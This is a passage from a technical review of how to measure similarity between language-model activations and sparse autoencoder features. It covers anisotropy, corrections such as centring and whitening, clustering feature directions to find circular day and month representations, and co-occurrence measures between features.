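$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot g ,$$

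where $g$ holds one learned scaling factor per coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling $x$ leaves the result unchanged, so the block's output does not depend on the length of $x$.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, argue that ordinary SAEs therefore respond to a quantity that the model discards. An ordinary encoder computes the inner product of $x$ with a direction $w_i$, which grows with the length of $x$. A long activation can switch on features that match its direction only loosely. They replaced the inner product with

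$$e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) ,$$

where training sets $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ this is an ordinary inner product up to scale, and with $a = 0$ length has no effect. On Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from $a = 0$, however, so it is not very surprising that the exponents stayed small.

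The features are better evidence. Both kinds of SAE reconstructed the activations equally well, but when Naihin and Stambler used the best single feature to classify texts, accuracy averaged 81% over eight tasks with the cosine score and 67% with the inner product. Most features of the ordinary SAE had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their firings were on the quarter of activations with the largest norms.

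Length still has some effect on the model because each block adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same output turns a longer activation less. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 6. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of two random activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. A large ratio is unsurprising, because swapping directions replaces nearly everything the activation represents.

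The ordinary SAE also did better on sentiment, by 3.5 percentage points. The cosine score lost its advantage in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average over coordinates. Cosine seems a reasonable default for models with RMSNorm, although these experiments trained SAEs and did not cluster activations.

The first token of a text also causes problems for Euclidean distance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that language models amplify the activation of one token, typically the first, to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others. K-means with Euclidean distance could use up a whole cluster on first tokens, whatever the words are.

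### Anisotropy

Activations that favour some directions are *anisotropic*. Researchers often measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations, which would be zero if activations pointed evenly in all directions.

One coordinate is enough to make this average high. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates, of which 767 have mean 0 and variance 1, while the last is always close to 50. For two unrelated tokens, the last coordinate adds $50^2 = 2{,}500$ to the inner product, and the other contributions cancel on average. The squared length of each activation is about $767 + 2{,}500 = 3{,}267$, so the expected cosine is

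$$\frac{2{,}500}{3{,}267} \approx 0.77 .$$

Subtracting 50 from the last coordinate brings the average back to 0.

The offset makes cosines hard to interpret, but it mostly preserves their order. If two tokens have a cosine of $c$ on the 767 ordinary coordinates, their full cosine is about $0.77 + 0.23c$. A rule that links all pairs with a cosine above 0.5 would therefore link nearly every pair, while nearest-neighbour lists would hardly change.

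A coordinate with a large variance is more harmful. Suppose the last coordinate instead has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 50. The average cosine of random pairs is then close to 0, so the usual measure does not reveal the problem. But this coordinate contributes 77% of the average squared distance and more than 99.9% of the variation in squared distance between pairs. Centring does not help, because the mean is already 0.

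### Dominant dimensions in earlier models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. Since the inner product is a sum, the cosine splits exactly into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i(x,y), \qquad c_i(x,y) = \frac{x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

Averaging $c_i$ over random pairs and dividing by the average cosine gives the share of that average due to coordinate $i$. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and four language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. They also removed the coordinate with the largest share, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

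| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Variation explained without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |

In GPT-2, the top coordinate mostly adds an offset to the cosines, since they vary in much the same way without it. In BERT, it also determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and found that between one and five of them dominated the later layers of every transformer they tested. In two older models that assign each word a fixed vector, the top coordinate contributed only 3% and 11% of the average cosine similarity.

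Euclidean distance had the same problem. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the few highest-variance coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances. In layer 11 they explained 97%, so checking one layer does not show whether another has the problem.

These coordinates were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text, so clusters based on them may reflect punctuation and position rather than topic. Setting the coordinates to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, although the mismatch between their influence on similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

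### Newer measurements

Speech models also have dominant dimensions. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, studied XLSR-53, which has 1,024 coordinates and was trained on recordings in 53 languages. In layers 1 to 23, the largest coordinate mean was about 3 to 10 times the second largest, while in most layers the typical coordinate had a mean below 1.

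Cosine similarities that are all close together can still put neighbours in a useful order. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues used spoken words as queries and ranked 1,000 recordings by cosine similarity, with ten recordings containing each word. On average, 55% of the top ten results contained the query word, compared with 17% for a standard set of acoustic measurements. One correct result was easy to get because the recording that supplied the query was among the 1,000, but random ranking would give only about 1%.

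In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the average cosine in 21 current language models from five families and counted how many principal components hold 98% of the variance. The table gives both for the layer where each model's languages overlap most.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
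| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity but very different geometry. OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, so its high average cosine must come mostly from a shared offset. In Qwen3, nearly all the variance lies in two directions, which therefore determine almost every Euclidean distance.

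Anisotropy does not seem to harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and were also the best at applying skills learned in English to other languages.

Part of the concentrated variance may come from the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that a few coordinates in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama reach values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, and identifies three of them in each model (447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2). According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few blocks add these values to the residual stream, where they persist until a late block cancels them. They are therefore present in the middle layers, which researchers often study.

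In a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a value of 17,536 in one coordinate of the first token's activation. If one token in 512 has this value and the others are near zero, the variance of that coordinate is about 600,000, which equals the total variance of 6,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 10. The leading principal component would then mostly separate first tokens from the others, so it makes sense to drop first tokens before computing any statistics.

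Anisotropy also changes how large a cosine must be to stand out from chance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream for different tokens. Their cosines averaged almost zero but had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A null baseline should therefore come from random pairs of vectors taken from the model.

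### Centring

The simplest correction subtracts the average activation $\mu$ from every activation:

$$x' = x - \mu .$$

Subtracting the mean activation from every vector removes a shared offset that affects cosine similarity, and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by comparing the cosine similarity of word representations with human ratings of word similarity. Agreement improved substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had very high variance.

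Centring may have little effect on neighbour lists. Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine came from other languages. Centring changed their score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.003 on average.

Centring has a risk when the sample is unbalanced, because the mean then lies close to the largest cluster. Suppose two clusters have centres 30 apart and variance 1 in each of 768 coordinates, and 90% of the sample comes from the first. After centring, the first cluster's centre is 3 from the origin and the second's is 27. The average cosine within the first cluster is

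$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 768} \approx 0.01 ,$$

while within the second it is $27^2/(27^2+768) \approx 0.49$. The clusters have exactly the same shape, but by cosine the larger one looks like noise. If 90% of a sample is English, for example, English tokens could look much less alike than French ones.

### Standardising and ranking

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

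$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

Every coordinate then contributes equally to the average squared distance. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, this was the most successful correction, improving agreement with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. The later layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle layers or better after the correction.

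Standardising coordinates can hide clusters when a coordinate varies a lot because it separates them. Suppose two equally large clusters have means of $-10$ and $+10$ on one coordinate, with variance 1 around those means and on each of 767 other coordinates. The average squared distance is 400 higher between clusters than within them, which is about five times the within-cluster standard deviation of 78. Standardising divides the informative coordinate by about 10, which shrinks the difference from 400 to 4. The standard deviation stays near 78, so the clusters almost disappear from the pairwise distances, although a cut along that coordinate would still separate them.

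Standardising also depends on the choice of axes. It cannot remove a dominant direction that is spread evenly over many coordinates.

A related correction replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same activation and then correlates the ranks. A dominant coordinate gets the highest rank whether its value is 50 or 5,000, and the researcher does not need a mean or standard deviation from a sample. Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranking improved agreement with human ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

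Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn a sentence into one vector. Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with labelled similarities of sentence pairs. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, rank-based similarity scored 0.053 higher than cosine on average, and Manhattan distance scored 0.028 higher than cosine. In the other ten, no alternative usefully improved on cosine. The size of the gain correlated with the share of variance in the top coordinate, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

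The gains were almost identical after Parupudi rescaled all vectors to length 1, so differences in vector length did not cause them. A fractional norm with $p = 0.5$, which also limits the influence of very large coordinates, beat cosine by 0.034.

### Removing leading components

Instead of rescaling coordinates, a researcher can delete the directions with the most variance. If $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the first $K$ principal components, the corrected activation is

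$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v_k \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\, v_k .$$

Removing the leading components works whether or not the dominant direction lies along a single coordinate. In Parupudi's nine uneven models, removing ten components raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the benefit did not come just from having fewer dimensions. In the ten more even models, removing the leading components lowered the score by 0.014, which suggests they contained some useful information.

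The number of components removed matters. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, and similarity scores from the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing one component worked better than removing seven in RoBERTa, but removing no number of components significantly improved agreement in the final layer of GPT-2.

Many clustering pipelines keep only the leading components to save computation and reduce noise, but this can discard useful information. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages an activation came from. In the layers where two components held 98% of the variance, a classifier that used only those components did no better than chance, while one that used only the remaining directions was right 96–99% of the time. Clustering after this reduction would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't distinguish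 between languages.

Leading components can also separate the clusters, as with the Gaussian clusters in the previous section. Before deciding whether to remove a component, a researcher can check whether it varies with something irrelevant, such as token position, punctuation or word length.

### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Whitening keeps all the principal components but rescales each one to have variance 1. If component $v_i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, the new coordinates are

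$$w_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}} .$$

Euclidean distance after whitening equals *Mahalanobis distance* before it:

$$D_M(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y)} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(v_i\cdot(x-y)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, notes that whitening is not unique, because rotating whitened data gives another valid whitening. Rotations change neither distances nor cosines, so this does not affect the clusters.

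Whitening stops high-variance directions from dominating, even when they are spread over many coordinates. But it gives every direction equal weight, so if the lowest-variance directions contain only noise, dividing by their small $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ amplifies that noise. Equal variances also raise the effective dimension to its maximum, $d$, so for data close to Gaussian, distances become as concentrated as they can be.

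With few samples, whitening can amplify noise even when all directions are equally important. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, so there is nothing to correct. With 10,000 samples, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about

$$\Big(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{4{,}096}{10{,}000}}\Big)^2 \approx 0.13 \quad\text{to}\quad \Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{4{,}096}{10{,}000}}\Big)^2 \approx 2.69 .$$

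Whitening divides by these estimates, so for new activations, one direction would count about 21 times as much in the squared distance as another, equivalent direction. With 100,000 samples, the factor falls to 2.3.

If there are no more samples than coordinates, some estimated variances are zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Whitening only the remaining directions also fails when the $N$ points span $N-1$ dimensions, because it puts every pair at exactly the same distance, $\sqrt{2(N-1)}$, whatever clusters the data contained. A common remedy is to add a constant to every $\lambda_i$, which limits how much whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance. A larger constant amplifies less noise but leaves more of the original imbalance.

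### An inner product from the output vocabulary

All the corrections so far depend only on statistics of the activations, not on which directions affect the model's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) instead derives an inner product from the output vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token $t$ by the inner product of the final activation with an output vector $\gamma_t$. The proposed inner product of two output vectors is $\gamma^\top C^{-1} \gamma'$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the vectors before taking their dot product.

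For final activations the matching inner product is $x^\top C\, y$, with $C$ rather than its inverse. The squared distance is then

$$(x-y)^\top C\,(x-y) = \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\gamma_t \cdot (x-y)\big) ,$$

which is the variance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores from $x$ and from $y$. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so two activations have distance zero exactly when they give the same predictions. A coordinate with huge values matters only if it affects the scores of some tokens more than others.

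Park and colleagues chose this inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, have perpendicular directions. In Llama-2-7B, the directions of most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. However, the argument applies only to the final activation. In a middle layer, a direction that has no immediate effect on the scores can still matter a great deal after the remaining blocks process it. The covariance also weights rare and common tokens equally.

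### Differences between word pairs

Li and colleagues encountered irrelevant variance when they clustered differences between word pairs. If a model represents "capital of" as one direction, Vienna minus Austria should be close to Bern minus Switzerland. Before turning to activations, they used k-means to cluster differences between the decoder directions of SAE features from Gemma-2-2b, and found mostly noise.

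The differences between early-layer activations were not well aligned either. A shared offset cannot explain this, because subtracting one activation from another cancels it. The main source of interference was word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Some of the other irrelevant directions had no clear linguistic meaning.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which they used to remove these distractors, looks for directions $w$ that maximise

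$$\frac{w^\top B\, w}{w^\top W\, w} ,$$

where $B$ is the covariance between the averages of the different relations and $W$ is the covariance within each relation. Word length varies a lot among pairs with the same relation, so it makes the denominator large and LDA gives it little weight. This is equivalent to whitening with $W$ instead of $\Sigma$ and then keeping the directions that best separate the averages. Ordinary whitening can shrink a direction because it separates clusters, whereas LDA shrinks only the variation inside them.

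Because LDA relies on labels, Li and colleagues' result shows that the activations contain information about the relations, but not that k-means could find the relations without labels. When there are fewer word pairs than activation coordinates (2,304 in Gemma-2-2b), LDA can also usually find directions that separate any set of labels, even shuffled ones.

A stricter test would be to fit LDA on some of the word pairs and check whether the remaining pairs still cluster by relation. An even more useful test would be to fit LDA on a few known relations and check whether k-means then finds relations that were not among the labels. If it did, researchers could use known relations to remove distractors such as word length, then search for new relations without labels.

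## Cosine similarity between feature directions

An SAE feature has the same decoder direction on every input, so researchers can compare two features without running the model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions.

Feature strengths are never negative, so two features with a cosine of −1 are distinct and move the activation in opposite directions along one line. They may describe the two ends of one quantity, yet cosine similarity places them as far apart as possible. A researcher who wants to group such pairs together can use the absolute value of the cosine instead.

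### Decoder or encoder

Each feature also has an encoder direction $w_j$, the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines how strongly the feature activates. Researchers usually compare decoder directions because these are what the features contribute to the reconstruction. An encoder direction also depends on which other features' contributions it has to exclude.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose activations have the form $x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, where the two unit decoder directions have a cosine of 0.6. To read off $a_1$ exactly, the encoder needs $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$, so $w_1$ must be perpendicular to $d_2$. Likewise, $w_2$ must be perpendicular to $d_1$. Within the plane of the two features, this gives

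$$\cos(w_1, d_1) = \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8, \qquad \cos(w_1, w_2) = -0.6 .$$

Each encoder direction is fairly close to its own decoder direction, but the two features look similar by decoder and opposed by encoder.

If activations hardly vary along some direction $v$, adding a multiple of $v$ to the encoder direction $w_j$ and adjusting the bias also leaves the feature's strengths almost unchanged. The same change to the decoder direction $d_j$ would add an error to the reconstruction whenever the feature fires, so training constrains the decoder much more tightly. In Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, a feature's encoder and decoder directions typically have a cosine of around 0.7.

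### The baseline for random directions

Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, but a nearest neighbour is the largest of many such cosines. For $m$ random directions, its expected cosine is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} .$$

This formula slightly overestimates the value. With $m = 16{,}384$ it gives $4.4/\sqrt{d}$, while a more exact calculation, which the table uses, gives $4.0/\sqrt{d}$.

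| Features | Coordinates | Expected cosine of nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.08 |
| 262,144 | 2,304 | 0.10 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.07 |

The size of the dictionary has little effect. Sixteen times as many features raise the baseline from 0.08 to only 0.10.

This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Decoder directions may not be, because they reconstruct activations that vary more in some directions than in others. If the directions were random but confined to 100 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbor among 16,384 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4. A stricter baseline would draw random vectors with the same covariance matrix as the decoder directions. It may be slightly too strict, because groups of related features also contribute to that covariance.

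### Nearest neighbours in trained SAEs

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the cosine similarity between SAE feature directions because they suspected that large SAEs might waste features. If the model represents a quantity as a circle or another curved shape, an SAE may cover that shape with more and more features, each firing on a smaller piece. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct things in the data because so many of its features covered a single shape of this kind. Features packed this closely on a low-dimensional shape should have cosines close to 1 with their neighbours.

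In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, cosine similarities between nearest-neighbour features were well above the level for random directions, but few were close to 1. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these features in one SAE with about 262,000 features and found that every nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens, so these were not pairs of working features that divide a concept between them.

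Many of the live features in the group fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the SAE may have begun to cover a curved shape and that training then switched off one feature of each crowded pair. It makes sense to remove dead features before looking at nearest neighbours, because decoder cosine can compare features that never fire, and some of the closest matches may be leftovers from training.

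By contrast, in an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, a substantial fraction of the 7,680 features had a neighbour with a very high cosine similarity. Michaud and colleagues point out that these may be duplicates. That SAE's training penalised the sum of feature strengths, so two identical features with strength 2 incurred the same penalty as one with strength 4. Training for the Gemma Scope SAEs penalised the number of active features, so activating a duplicate increased the penalty.

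The scarcity of cosines near 1 rules out only some kinds of crowding. If 26 features are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of about 0.97. But if 10,000 features are scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions, the cosine between nearest neighbours is typically only about 0.94. An SAE could therefore use thousands of features to cover one higher-dimensional shape without producing a peak near 1.

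### From cosines to multi-dimensional features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used cosine similarities between the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for concepts that need more than one dimension. They reasoned that two directions can span a plane, but both would usually have to be active to reconstruct a point in it. Because training penalises active features, the SAE should instead learn many directions spread around the plane, close enough together for clustering to group them.

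Their method has four steps:

1. Build an affinity graph whose edge weights come from the cosines between decoder directions.
2. Cluster the graph.
3. For each cluster $C$, run activations through the SAE and keep only the contribution of that cluster, $r(x) = \sum_{j \in C} f_j(x)\, d_j$. Skip any token on which no feature in the cluster fires.
4. Apply PCA to the vectors $r(x)$ and check whether the resulting cloud of points is *irreducible*, meaning that it does not break down into simpler features.

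Engels et al. (2024) used spectral clustering to group about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. Spectral clustering was too slow for the 65,536 features of their Mistral-7B SAE, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Random directions would almost never pass that threshold, since their nearest neighbours in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about 0.07.

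A cloud can be reducible in two ways. It may combine two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude. Or it may combine features that never occur together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. Engels and colleagues measured both on two principal components at a time. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane, so independent quantities score near zero. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band:

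$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big( |v \cdot r + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E\big[(v \cdot r + c)^2\big]} \Big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1 ,$$

where $r$ now stands for a point in that plane. If two perpendicular features each fire half the time and never together, one band holds at least half the points. For an evenly filled circle, the best band holds about 22%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, so they ranked clusters by the first multiplied by one minus the second.

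### The circles for days and months

In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the 20th century in a third. In Mistral-7B, the method found circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the features fired, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

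Engels and colleagues found only five circles in the roughly 2,500 clusters they inspected by hand, about 500 from GPT-2 and about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 from Mistral. The automatic ranking would have shortened the search in GPT-2, where it placed days 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000. However, another reasonable way of combining the two indices moved months down to 105th.

Among so many plots, some will resemble circles by accident, so the calendar order is important evidence. Seven items can go around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and twelve items can do so in about 20 million. Chance could conceivably put the days in order somewhere in a large search, but it is very unlikely to order the months, and it certainly would not do so in both models. In Mistral's circles, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter"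 between December and January.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the plane that clustering had found for the days of the week. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the day's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts. They subtracted the model's score for the new correct answer from its score for the old one. The average difference at layer 8 was −2.01, so the model now favoured the new answer. A plane fitted directly to activations from these prompts did only slightly better, at −2.58. This is good evidence that the plane contains enough information to change the answer. Because the rest of the activation was averaged out, the test does not show how much the model normally relies on the plane.

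A circle can also exist without supporting this kind of arithmetic. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, while Mistral answered 31 and 125.

The clustering depends on the cosine similarity threshold. When Engels and colleagues varied it for Mistral, low values merged all the features into one cluster and high values put each feature in its own cluster. The cluster for days of the week appeared across a range of intermediate values. Changing the number of neighbours per feature made little difference.

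### How redundant the clusters are

If many features cover one low-dimensional shape, a cluster should contain more features than the dimensions it spans. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports median ratios of features to dimensions of 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. These ratios are for clusters of more than three features, and the number of dimensions is how many hold 80% of a cluster's variance.

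Those ratios need a baseline too, because even a cluster with no redundancy scores above 1. For example, 11 perpendicular decoder directions vary equally along 10 dimensions after PCA subtracts their mean. Eight of those dimensions hold 80% of the variance, so the ratio is 11/8, or about 1.38. For any cluster size above three, perpendicular directions give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. The ratio is the same if every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, because subtracting the mean removes the component they share.

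Mistral's median is therefore only a little above the value for features with no redundancy, and GPT-2's is moderately above it. The typical cluster shows some redundancy, but far less than twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle, which would score 6.

A high ratio would not mean that the features are copies, either. Twelve features for the months span two dimensions, but merging them into one would lose which month it is. A small group of features also may not capture the whole concept. The same paper selected 77 features in Mistral's SAE that respond to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total strength on those words.

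### Related features at right angles

Clustering by decoder cosine assumes that related features point in similar directions, but when related features lie on a circle, many pairs do not. Suppose the features for the twelve months are spaced 30° apart around a circle.

| Pair | Angle | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January and February | 30° | 0.87 |
| January and March | 60° | 0.50 |
| January and April | 90° | 0 |
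| January and July | 180° | −1 |

If the directions for the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, January and April have a cosine similarity of 0, about the same as two random directions in a high-dimensional space. The average over all pairs of $n$ such directions is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.09 for the months, so a method that looks for high average similarity within each group would reject this one. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, notes that high cosine similarities among the days of the week are not the interesting part of what Engels and colleagues found.

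The Mistral method can still recover the circle because it needs only a chain of links between neighbours, from January to February, February to March, and so on around the year. If the days of the week are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are 51° apart and have a cosine of 0.62, which also passes the threshold of 0.5. With five evenly spaced features, neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31, so the method would link none of them. A component that all the features share, like the one that turns the circles into cones, raises every cosine and makes linking easier. If the shared component is as large as the circular one, January and April have a cosine of 0.5, and January and July are perpendicular.

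A gap in the chain can also split one feature into two clusters. Four feature directions at 0°, 30°, 100° and 130° in one plane can form two clusters, because the closest pair across the gap has a cosine of only 0.34. Both clusters span the same plane. This contradicts the argument by Engels and colleagues that different clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces because no link between them passes the threshold.

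The more serious problem is that an SAE may not produce a chain at all. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points all had the same length, the SAEs often kept adding features. When the length varied, improvement stopped at about two features per dimension. They think the SAEs probably learned one feature for each direction along each axis. For a circle, this means four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and no positive similarity threshold would link any of them. They consider varying length the more realistic case, and the cones in GPT-2 support this.

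A TopK SAE in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* also used close to two features per dimension on synthetic data with known subspaces. With 64 active features allowed per input, it used about 2, 8, 18 and 32 features for subspaces of 1, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions.

The same paper also proves a result that seems to contradict this. If training penalises the sum of strengths, adding another direction within the subspace always lowers the loss, provided the penalty is not too large. For example, a point of length 1 halfway between two axes needs strengths totalling about 1.41 if only the axes are available, but a strength of only 1 if a feature points directly at it. However, the proof assumes the best possible strengths for every input, which a real encoder may not find, and it does not cover TopK.

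The spacing of the directions also depends on how many features can fire at once. If only one can fire at a time, reconstructing a circle to within 10% takes 32 directions, and neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If two can fire together, four directions, each perpendicular to its neighbours, reconstruct the circle exactly. Clustering by cosine similarity would find the circle only in the first case, even though both sets of directions represent the same concept.

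This may be one reason the search found so few circles. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, are hard to recognise, or are missed by their clustering. Days and months may be unusually easy to find because they take a few separate values, and an SAE can give each value its own direction. Engels and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by the larger of the cosine and a co-occurrence measure. This could help with the four perpendicular features, because any two neighbouring ones fire together on the points between them.

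## Co-occurrence measures between features

Two features with perpendicular decoder directions may still fire on much of the same text. A *co-occurrence measure* scores two features by how often they fire together, without using their directions. Most of these measures use the same four counts: how often both features fire, only the first fires, only the second fires, and neither fires. They can still disagree completely about which features belong together, mainly because they treat rare and common features differently. The counts depend on how strongly a feature must activate to count as firing, and on the length of text within which two features must fire to count as firing together.

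### The table of joint firing

Suppose a researcher divides a text sample into $N$ blocks and records which features fire in each. For features $i$ and $j$, every block falls into one of four cells: both fire, only $i$ fires, only $j$ fires, or neither fires.

| | $j$ fires | $j$ does not fire | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $i$ fires | $n_{11}$ | $n_{10}$ | $n_i$ |
| $i$ does not fire | $n_{01}$ | $n_{00}$ | $N - n_i$ |
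| Total | $n_j$ | $N - n_j$ | $N$ |

The common measures combine these counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple matching | $\dfrac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{N}$ | share of blocks where both fire or neither does |
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$ | of the blocks where either fires, the share where both do |
| Dice | $\dfrac{2\,n_{11}}{n_i+n_j}$ | joint firings relative to the average firing count |
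| Overlap | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{\min(n_i,\,n_j)}$ | share of the rarer feature's firings that coincide with the other's |
| Conditional probability, $P(j \mid i)$ | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{n_i}$ | how often $j$ fires when $i$ does |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$ | correlation between the two yes-or-no records |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\ln \dfrac{N\,n_{11}}{n_i\,n_j}$ | log of the joint count over the count expected by chance |

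Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard score, so both rank all pairs in the same order. Conditional probability is the only measure here that depends on the order of the two features.

If two features fire independently, they fire together in $n_i n_j / N$ blocks on average. The numerator of phi is $N n_{11} - n_i n_j$, so phi is zero when the joint count $n_{11}$ equals that average. PMI is also zero in that case. The other measures do not correct for chance.

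### Three pairs of features

Three invented pairs show how much this matters. In a sample of 10,000 blocks, the features of a *rare pair* each fire in 100 blocks and fire together in 50. The features of a *common pair* each fire in 5,000 blocks and fire together in 2,500, the number expected by chance. In a *nested pair*, feature $i$ fires in 100 blocks and feature $j$ fires in 5,000, including all 100 of those. For example, feature $i$ might respond to Python error messages and feature $j$ to code in general.

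| | Rare pair | Common pair | Nested pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple matching | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
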